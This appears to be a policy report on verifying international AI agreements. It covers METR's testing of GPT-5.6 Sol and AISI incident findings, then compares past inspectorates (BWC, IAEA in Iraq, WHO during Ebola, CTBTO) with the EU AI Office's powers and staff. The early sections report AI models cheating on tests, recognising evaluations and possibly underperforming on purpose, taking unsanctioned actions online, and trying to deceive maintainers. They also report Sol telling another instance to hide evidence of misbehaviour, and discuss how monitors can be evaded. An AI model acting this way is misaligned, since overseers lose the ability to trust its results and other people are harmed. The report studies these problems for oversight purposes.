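METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would take, whatever time the model needs. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

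P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model will complete 20% of 8-hour tasks.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a few faulty or unusual tasks can greatly change an estimate in that range.

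Cheating also complicated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
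| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

Suppose an agreement required extra controls on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under either of the others. The agreement would have to specify how to score cheating, and the best choice might depend on the harm being assessed. A model that finds a way into files the testers had hidden has not completed the programming task honestly, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems.

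METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That may be a sensible judgement, but if an inspectorate relied partly on evidence from the company it was inspecting, rival governments might not accept its verdict.

### When a model recognises the test

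A model shows "evaluation awareness" when it recognises that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically recognise tests and behave better in them. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

Tests of what a model tends to do become especially unreliable when the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model would behave harmfully in 10% of real uses, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see harm in only 2% of runs. In ten runs, their chance of seeing it at least once would fall from 65% to 18%. More runs would help if the model recognised tests at random, but would add very little if it recognised something that all the tests share.

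Tests of ability can also be unreliable, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. It is also considering probes that look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity, and more realistic simulations, though it does not know whether such simulations are feasible.

Reasoning traces help as long as they remain honest and readable. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning. The misbehaviour METR could see in Sol also somewhat reassured it, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might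 have learned to evade detection. A clean result from such a model would be weak evidence of safety.

### Keeping the test contained

Removing a model's safeguards and telling it to attack something is itself risky, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Jungco notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent behind the Hugging Face breach also accessed four other public services. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in its own tests had done something similar.

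AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

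AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of anything. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the tests as they ran, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

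AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international body with a single test facility could lose two months of inspections in the same way. AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but removes some tools a real attacker would have.

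US agencies published voluntary guidance for such tests on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists its main precautions, including a short list of permitted network connections, disposable equipment, shutdown procedures and checks by outside auditors. The guidance also defines a control incident, roughly as a significant action by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that under this definition the AI system is the source of the incident, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. Negotiators who wanted a common rule on reporting incidents could start from this definition.

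### Must an evaluator match the developer?

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being able to build a bomb. Rost argues that verifying AI capability is different from verifying physical material because it requires evaluators to be as capable as those they inspect. He adds that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Zero Energy is a partial counterexample. AISI's staff did not know of a way into the network, but they could tell when a model had found one because it produced the right credential. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Neither AISI nor METR builds frontier models. Their staff need to understand hacking, software and experiment design, which are different skills from training a model on billions of dollars' worth of chips.

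The argument is much stronger when the evaluator reports that a model can't do something, because that finding depends on how well the evaluator drew out the model's abilities. The developer knows the model better, has probably spent longer learning to get good results from it, and can run it as often as it likes. METR used a setup guide that OpenAI had written for outside assessors. AISI described even its Zero Energy results as a minimum and said the models could probably do more. An evaluator therefore has to come close to the developer's skill in using the model, though not in building it, before others should put much weight on a negative result.

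Some commitments don't require that kind of result. Counting chips to check a compute limit is much more like nuclear inspection. Inspectors who review a company's test records need to know enough to notice a poor test.

AI tools could make up for some of the missing skill. METR already uses language models to flag cheating, and AISI combined automated scanning with expert review when it searched its 122 runs for misconduct. To measure how well this kind of checking works, METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside their main one and had another model review their actions and flag any agent that was pursuing something else. The results depended on how strong the reviewing model was relative to the agent.

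An inspectorate would therefore want a monitor about as capable as the model under test, and it might have to get one from a company it inspects. The company or its government could raise the price or withdraw access. The US directive of June 2026, which cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, would have disabled an international inspectorate that relied on them. A monitor from the same developer might also share the tested model's blind spots, or even cooperate with it. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

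A body could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that these models are four to six months behind the frontier. The body would gain independence, but it would be checking the newest models with a weaker one. It could measure the effect of using a weaker model by planting known violations, as METR did, and counting how many the model missed. People would still have to design those trials and judge the disputed cases.

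## What happened to international bodies whose mandates exceeded their means?

Governments have often given international bodies large duties without the people, powers or money to carry them out. They did so with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Iraq before 1991, and with the World Health Organization (WHO) before the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO), by contrast, has a monitoring network that works well, but its treaty is not in force.

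### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Members who suspect a breach can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At first the convention had no permanent staff.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government doubted this, but no one had the right to send investigators. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors eventually exposed the programme. The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme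 in 1992.

Inspectors might not have found the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made real medicines. A visitor would have seen fermenters and freeze-dryers, which a vaccine plant also needs.

### The technical study and the draft protocol

In September 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group met four times in Geneva and identified 21 possible measures in its final report (VEREX, 1993). These included off-site measures, such as satellite surveillance and reading scientific publications, and on-site measures, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and monitoring a plant continuously.

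VEREX assessed how well each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what staff and equipment it required, and how far it endangered commercial secrets. It concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying. Some combinations looked more useful, especially those that included declarations, which inspectors can compare with what they see. But combining measures could also add their weaknesses together. Many of the measures would first require agreed lists of dangerous agents and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up.

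The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials were useful evidence about confidentiality, but they couldn't show whether inspectors would recognise a weapons programme that managers were trying to hide.

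Negotiators then held 24 sessions on a binding protocol between January 1995 and August 2001, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological arms control*. The Arms Control Association says the draft would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with about 250 employees. States would have declared certain facilities, the organisation would have visited some of them, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach.

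The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001 and said that no changes could rescue it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the negotiations broke down that summer.

### Could any number of inspectors verify biology?

In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley gave the fullest case that inspectors could not verify a ban on biological weapons. He first compared them with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of plants. Those plants need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit every declared plant, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said the United States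 alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list changed often.

States would therefore declare only some of the facilities that mattered, and inspectors would visit only some of those. Most visits would also be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat. Visiting every relevant site regularly would require a larger organisation, with more staff with rare skills, than any negotiator was willing to consider.

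The argument so far is about resources, and the inspection game described earlier shows how much they matter. Suppose 100 of the protocol organisation's 250 employees were inspectors, working in teams of five, and each team made 15 visits a year. Together they could visit 300 sites a year. In a country with 10,000 relevant sites, they would have a 3% chance of visiting the one in violation. Even if they recognised every violation they saw, a state would be deterred only if its loss from being caught were more than 32 times its gain from cheating. With ten times as many inspectors, the chance would be 30%, and a loss of about 2.3 times the gain would be enough.

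Mahley also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would fail to provide useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, more inspectors wouldn't help, because they wouldn't recognise a violation when they reached it. He further argued that visits would put trade secrets and work on defences against biological weapons at risk, and that rivals could use the visits to spread false accusations.

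Supporters of the protocol replied that random visits were not meant to catch cheats on their own. They argued that declarations, visits and investigations on request would reinforce one another, so that a government considering a weapons programme could not be confident of hiding it. The same example partly supports this argument. If declarations and intelligence narrowed 10,000 sites to 500, the original 300 visits would have a 60% chance of reaching the right one. But if inspectors recognised a violation only one time in 20, the overall chance of detection would fall back to 3%.

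The dispute is therefore largely about how often a skilled inspector would recognise a hidden programme. The two trial inspections did not test this. In a better test, one team would disguise mock weapons work at a real plant and another would look for it.

New technology may help inspectors detect violations. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes a project at two universities in Hamburg to monitor industrial production without revealing confidential details. An AI model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and flags deviations, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. The research is at an early stage, and such a monitor would help only at plants inspectors already knew about.

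In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) sees, despite technical progress, a remaining gap between what is technically possible and what member states consider politically feasible and financially acceptable. The 2001 talks might have failed even without US opposition, because some governments wanted the protocol to end export controls, and many of the countries that applied those controls found this unacceptable.

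### The convention in 2026

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention created an Implementation Support Unit with three posts in 2006 and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The unit organises meetings, collects the information states send about their laboratories, and helps them carry out the convention at home. It has no mandate to check whether the information is true.

In 2022 the members also set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, say the group's mandate allows it to consider legally binding measures. They list Russia's 2022 accusations against the United States and Ukraine among the events that brought verification back onto the agenda.

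By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). An inspectorate was much further off than that figure suggests. The draft's two new mechanisms would review scientific developments and promote international cooperation, and the agreed text on verification covered only what future discussions might address.

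The agreement was also provisional. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group works by consensus and that no state has to stand by an agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. At the ninth session, the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

The group scheduled its last five working days for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding". Even if the group agreed on everything, that would not give the convention's staff the right to enter a laboratory.

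### The IAEA in Iraq before 1991

The IAEA, unlike the BWC, had inspectors, laboratories and a legal right to visit nuclear facilities. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, meaning checks that it was not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, at agreed points inside the facilities it had named.

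The agency had a couple of hundred inspectors for the whole world, and its members had held its budget at zero real growth since the mid-1980s. Governments had designed its inspection system in the early 1970s to detect a state removing material from a declared civilian plant, so inspectors counted fuel, attached seals and reviewed camera footage. Even if they did all of this perfectly, they could still learn nothing about an undeclared plant.

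Iraq took advantage of this. At Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked the fuel of research reactors while Iraqi scientists studied uranium enrichment in other buildings on the site. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Iraq was also building a large, undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Iraq used powerful electromagnets to separate the uranium, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient.

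The programme came to light because Iraq was defeated in the 1991 war. The Security Council then gave inspectors much wider access than any safeguards agreement did, and they uncovered the enrichment work within months. Iraq had not completed a weapon.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a plan to take highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and use it in a bomb. More staff might have helped here, because more frequent inspections would have given Iraq less time to remove the uranium unnoticed. But under the same rules, extra inspectors would have had no more right to enter Iraq's hidden plants.

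### What new powers and new techniques each achieved

The IAEA's existing agreements already allowed it to request a special inspection if it considered a state's information inadequate, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared facility. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, reaffirmed the power and told states to supply the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Neither decision required a new treaty.

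In 1993 the agency began a wider review called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years allowed for it. The programme separated measures the agency could adopt under its existing powers from those that would need new powers. The agency began adopting the first group in 1995.

The most important new technique was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, where analysts look for microscopic particles and measure the proportions of different forms of uranium in them. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. A particle with a much higher share shows that enriched material has been nearby, even if someone has since removed the equipment. The agency could use this technique anywhere its inspectors already had the right to enter.

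The second part led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places and take environmental samples there at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already inspecting.

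The table applies these reforms to Iraq's programme as it stood before 1991. The last column is a judgement, since Iraq might have changed its plans if it had faced better inspections.

| Reform | Did it need new legal authority? | What it might have achieved in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling where inspectors already had access | No | Found traces of enrichment at Tuwaitha, but not at Tarmiya |
| Special inspections of undeclared sites | No, but the Board had to support their use | Reached Tarmiya, if the agency had evidence pointing there |
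| Wider declarations | Yes | Given inspectors a false statement to disprove |
| Short-notice access to other buildings | Yes | Let inspectors enter the enrichment laboratories at Tuwaitha |
| Sampling in those buildings | Yes, for entry | Exposed enrichment work even after Iraq had removed the machines |

Sampling made inspectors' existing access more useful, and the protocol gave them more places to sample. Without sampling, even inspectors who gained entry would have had to arrive before the equipment was removed, and sampling would have been useless at sites they could not enter.

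The agency also now compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with material from elsewhere, such as trade data and satellite images (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). One database gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. Software tags each item and estimates its relevance, and an analyst responsible for the country concerned then corrects or discards it. The agency uses the results in roughly annual evaluations of each state's whole nuclear programme.

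This work needs skilled analysts but little new access. It can show inspectors where to look, and the Additional Protocol gives them a better chance of getting there. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002.

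### WHO and the Ebola epidemic

WHO had a legal framework for the 2014 Ebola emergency. The International Health Regulations, which bind all WHO members, require states to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain the means to detect them, and allow WHO's Director-General to declare an international emergency. The epidemic began in West Africa in 2013. By May 2015 there had been more than 26,000 cases and more than 11,000 deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August 2014, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold.

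The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent review requested by WHO's governing board, concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the organisational culture to deliver a full emergency response. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, the core team for outbreaks and emergencies in WHO's whole African region had fewer than ten people.

Member states' compulsory dues provided less than a quarter of WHO's programme budget. Donors gave the rest voluntarily and largely decided how WHO could spend it. None of the core budget was reserved for emergency response. For years, members had refused to raise their dues even in line with inflation, and WHO's purchasing power had fallen by a third since 2000. In May 2015, with the epidemic still under way, members declined the Director-General's request for a 5% increase.

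The members had also neglected their own duties. By November 2014, 64 states had told WHO that they had the basic ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, as the regulations require. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their position. The states had assessed themselves, which the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel considered unacceptable without some outside check.

A lack of money does not fully explain the failure, because WHO received warnings in time. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the African office sent them, some after visiting the field, and so did the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Either the staff's warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognise their importance. The panel described an organisation that discouraged open criticism and seemed to hope that diplomacy would be enough. Its leaders worried about challenging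 governments and about the economic damage that declaring an emergency would do. The panel also attributed part of the delay to earlier criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

This is the false-alarm problem from the inspection game. An epidemic grows while leaders wait for stronger evidence. A larger field team would have improved the warnings, but it would not have made leaders more willing to act on them.

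More than 40 countries imposed travel and trade restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice, which hurt the countries reporting outbreaks and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. A country that expects such restrictions has a strong reason to hide its next outbreak. Several of the affected governments at first denied cases or played down their extent.

Given money, WHO could hire people faster than it could prepare them. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that the largest gaps in skills were in coordination and leadership. WHO sent people for too short a time, some lacked the necessary expertise, and some still did not know whom they reported to. It also had to work out rules on insurance and medical evacuation during the crisis. A body that plans to borrow experts in an emergency needs to settle these matters beforehand.

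### Did the reforms at WHO work?

The panel considered whether governments should create a new emergency agency. It estimated that setting one up would take one to two years and cost at least $100 million, with overheads of at least $100 million a year before the agency ran any programmes. The agency would also still have depended on WHO for medical expertise. The panel therefore recommended a single emergency centre inside WHO, with its own oversight board and a $100 million contingency fund.

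In 2016, WHO started its Health Emergencies Programme, which brought its outbreak and humanitarian work under one management. A new oversight committee reported on the programme's progress. Member states had agreed in 2015 to create a contingency fund that the Director-General could spend in the first days of an outbreak, before donors had responded to an appeal. However, they left the fund to rely on voluntary donations.

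The later record is mixed. When Ebola broke out in Équateur province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, WHO and the government responded quickly, and the outbreak ended in under three months after 54 cases and 33 deaths. A new vaccine and the country's long experience of Ebola also helped, so the outcome can't be attributed to the reforms alone.

A second outbreak that year, in the east of the country, caused about 3,470 cases and almost 2,300 deaths before it ended in 2020. WHO had far more staff there than it had in West Africa, but armed groups attacked health workers, and many residents distrusted the authorities. The Director-General declared an international emergency in July 2019, nearly a year after the outbreak began. His expert committee had previously advised against it three times.

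WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have done so about a week earlier. But the panel also found that many countries then waited through February to see what would happen. Their delay mattered more than WHO's, because it lasted a month and came after they had been warned.

The 2015 panel had proposed an earlier, intermediate level of alert, but in 2024 member states instead agreed to add a higher level, called a pandemic emergency. In 2022 they had also agreed to raise their compulsory dues gradually towards half of WHO's core budget. Nine years of work on emergency capacity did not protect WHO from its largest funder's decision to leave. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw, and WHO cut its budget and workforce that year.

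### The test-ban organisation's working network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 ratifications missing, including those of the United States, China, India and North Korea. The treaty's organisation in Vienna is therefore formally a preparatory commission, although it has about 300 staff and an annual budget of roughly $130 million.

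Members of the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization have built most of the planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater sensors detect the sound of explosions at sea, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also detect radioactive gases. Vibrations can show that an explosion took place, but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive xenon traced to the place and time of the explosion is much stronger evidence that it was.

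North Korea has tested the network six times.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Radioactive gas that analysts could link to the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan almost two months later |
| January 2016 | 4.9 | None conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | None conclusive |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | None conclusive |

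The network recorded every explosion that North Korea announced, including the first, which was very small and took place before many of the stations existed. It detected gas from the tests less consistently, because a well-sealed underground test may release very little and the wind has to carry it to a station. These results can't show how often the network would miss a test that a country tried to hide, since that country would choose a smaller explosion and try harder to muffle it.

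An on-site inspection could settle a doubtful case. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs such as disturbed ground and leaking gas, if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approved. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's organisation has practised instead, with large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Its staff send data and analysis to member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

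North Korea carried out five more tests after the network detected the first. It has not signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it, and the treaty provided no penalty. The Security Council imposed sanctions under its own powers. In terms of the inspection game, the network made detection very likely, but the loss a violator could expect depended entirely on other institutions.

Governments that will not bring the treaty into force have paid for its monitoring for decades, perhaps partly because the data are already useful to them. Members receive the same records as the great powers, and tsunami warning centres use some of them. The network also monitors the whole planet from outside the places where a test might happen, so a state can support it without opening a sensitive site to foreigners.

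### Which shortage was decisive?

The table compares the four cases. "Political will" here means governments' willingness to grant powers, pay for them and act on a warning.

| | BWC | IAEA in Iraq | WHO and Ebola | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A ban, with no body to check it | Wide on paper, narrow in practice | To declare an emergency, but not to compel states | To monitor, but not to inspect |
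| Access | None | Declared sites only | Dependent on governments | Good from a distance, none on site |
| Skill | Disputed | Strong at counting declared material | Strong in medicine, weak in managing crises | Strong |
| Money | Almost none | Flat budget | No core emergency funds | Enough to build most of the network |
| Political will | Too little for a protocol | Grew after 1991 | Weak before the epidemic and uneven after it | Enough for monitoring, too little for ratification |
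| Decisive shortage | Political will | Authority and access | Money for the response, willingness to raise the alarm | Political will |

A shortage was decisive if fixing it alone would probably have changed the result. By this test, the IAEA's decisive shortage was access, because with twice as many inspectors and the same rules it would probably still have missed Tarmiya. WHO lacked both emergency staff and leaders willing to confront governments. More staff would have helped contain Ebola once the response began, but the late declaration had more to do with the leaders' reluctance.

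The BWC is the least certain of the four cases. Governments refused to create an inspectorate, so they certainly lacked the political will. But if Mahley was right that inspectors could not recognise a violation, the 250 staff in the draft protocol would have helped little. We therefore can't infer from the lack of an inspectorate how well one would have worked.

Political will was decisive every time, since governments control the money and the rules. But it was much easier to find for some tasks than for others, and the design of the work affected how much was needed. Governments accepted seismic stations and cotton swabs more readily than unlimited inspections. Technical staff who can get more evidence out of the access they already have may reduce how much political will verification needs.

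We cannot tell from these cases how often capacity matters, because they are well known for something that went badly wrong or, at the CTBTO, for something that worked in unusual circumstances. An understaffed body that never faced a crisis would attract little attention, and so would a well-staffed one that quietly deterred a violation. The official reviews are also biased, since investigators who arrive after a disaster can usually find a shortage of something. A fair estimate would require choosing inspectorates without regard to how they fared, as Gray did for trade organisations, and using staffing figures recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

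## What can the EU AI Office enforce with the staff it has?

The European Commission's AI Office is the only supranational body with binding powers over the companies that build frontier models. No one knows yet how well it will do, but its powers can already be compared with its staffing. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever they are based. The office has no authority over foreign governments, so it could not check whether a state was complying with a treaty.

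Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply, while Meta has not.

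### The powers in order of use

Article 91 lets the office demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate an advanced model to investigate a systemic risk. It may use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

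Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the office can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. These formal powers go well beyond the access that OpenAI gave METR to GPT-5.6 Sol.

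Under Article 93, the office can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. But it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an office that cannot carry out a convincing evaluation cannot demand these measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can act faster and keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the rules.

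Before either step, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often offer remedies to avoid a formal finding against them.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies to companies that ignore an information request or refuse access, according to Mondaq and the text of Article 101. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these cases, 1% or €7.5 million.

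The inspection game gives a rough idea of how much a fine would deter. Suppose a company gains 6% of its annual turnover if it skips a required precaution to release a model early and isn't caught, but loses 3% instead if the office finds out. The chance of detection would have to exceed two-thirds for compliance to be more profitable. If the company would also lose a year of European sales, worth 20% of its turnover, a 21% chance would be enough. So the threat to restrict a model could deter far more than the largest possible fine, at least for a company that sells a lot in Europe.

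A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and outside technical experts it hires can examine the evidence, including confidential documents. The office's staff must therefore produce results that will withstand criticism from people who may know the model better than they do.

Mondaq lists inspections of premises and interviews among the office's powers over certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, but not among its powers over the models themselves. To check how a laboratory isolates a model during testing, the office would therefore have to rely on documents and its access to the provider's computers.

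### How many people does the office have?

The most recent official count comes from a written reply that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament before the powers took effect in August. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

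Press figures differ somewhat. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower count for the unit in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a later estimate from the New York Times. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, gives a lower total for the whole office.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Staff |
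|---|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen's reply, in Pisonero Hernández | Before August 2026 | Whole office | More than 140 |
| Virkkunen's reply, in Pisonero Hernández | Before August 2026 | AI safety unit | Over 40 |
| Stan | 28 July 2026 | AI safety unit | 36 |
| New York Times, in Uuk | 27 September 2026 | AI safety unit | About 40 |
| The New Indian Express | October 2026 | Whole office | About 125 |

The differences could reflect departures, vacancies or different ways of counting contractors, but they matter little here. The office's total headcount is a poor measure of inspection capacity because most of its staff work outside the safety unit, on tasks such as promoting the use of AI, writing guidance and enforcing rules on other AI systems.

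The safety unit covers five kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights. If 40 people divided their time equally among these risks, each would have the equivalent of eight people, including managers and lawyers. For comparison, UK AISI needed five months and an outside security company to build one cyber range.

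Pour Demain, an advocacy group, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the group judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not say how it arrived at 160. That number is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the comparison probably exaggerates the gap because some people in other units also work on general-purpose models.

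Amendments to the AI Act have also expanded the office's duties, giving it sole supervision of AI systems that companies build on their own models, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Christoph warned that these tasks would worsen the office's staff shortage.

### Experts from outside

The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists. The European Commission says most work in universities and others in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society. They serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three come from any one country. Their fields include model evaluation, cyberattacks, companies' own security and measuring compute.

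The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority must approve an alert, which must name the provider and give facts and reasons. An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and demand measures. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives the provider extra duties under Article 55. One-third of the members can authorise a request for information.

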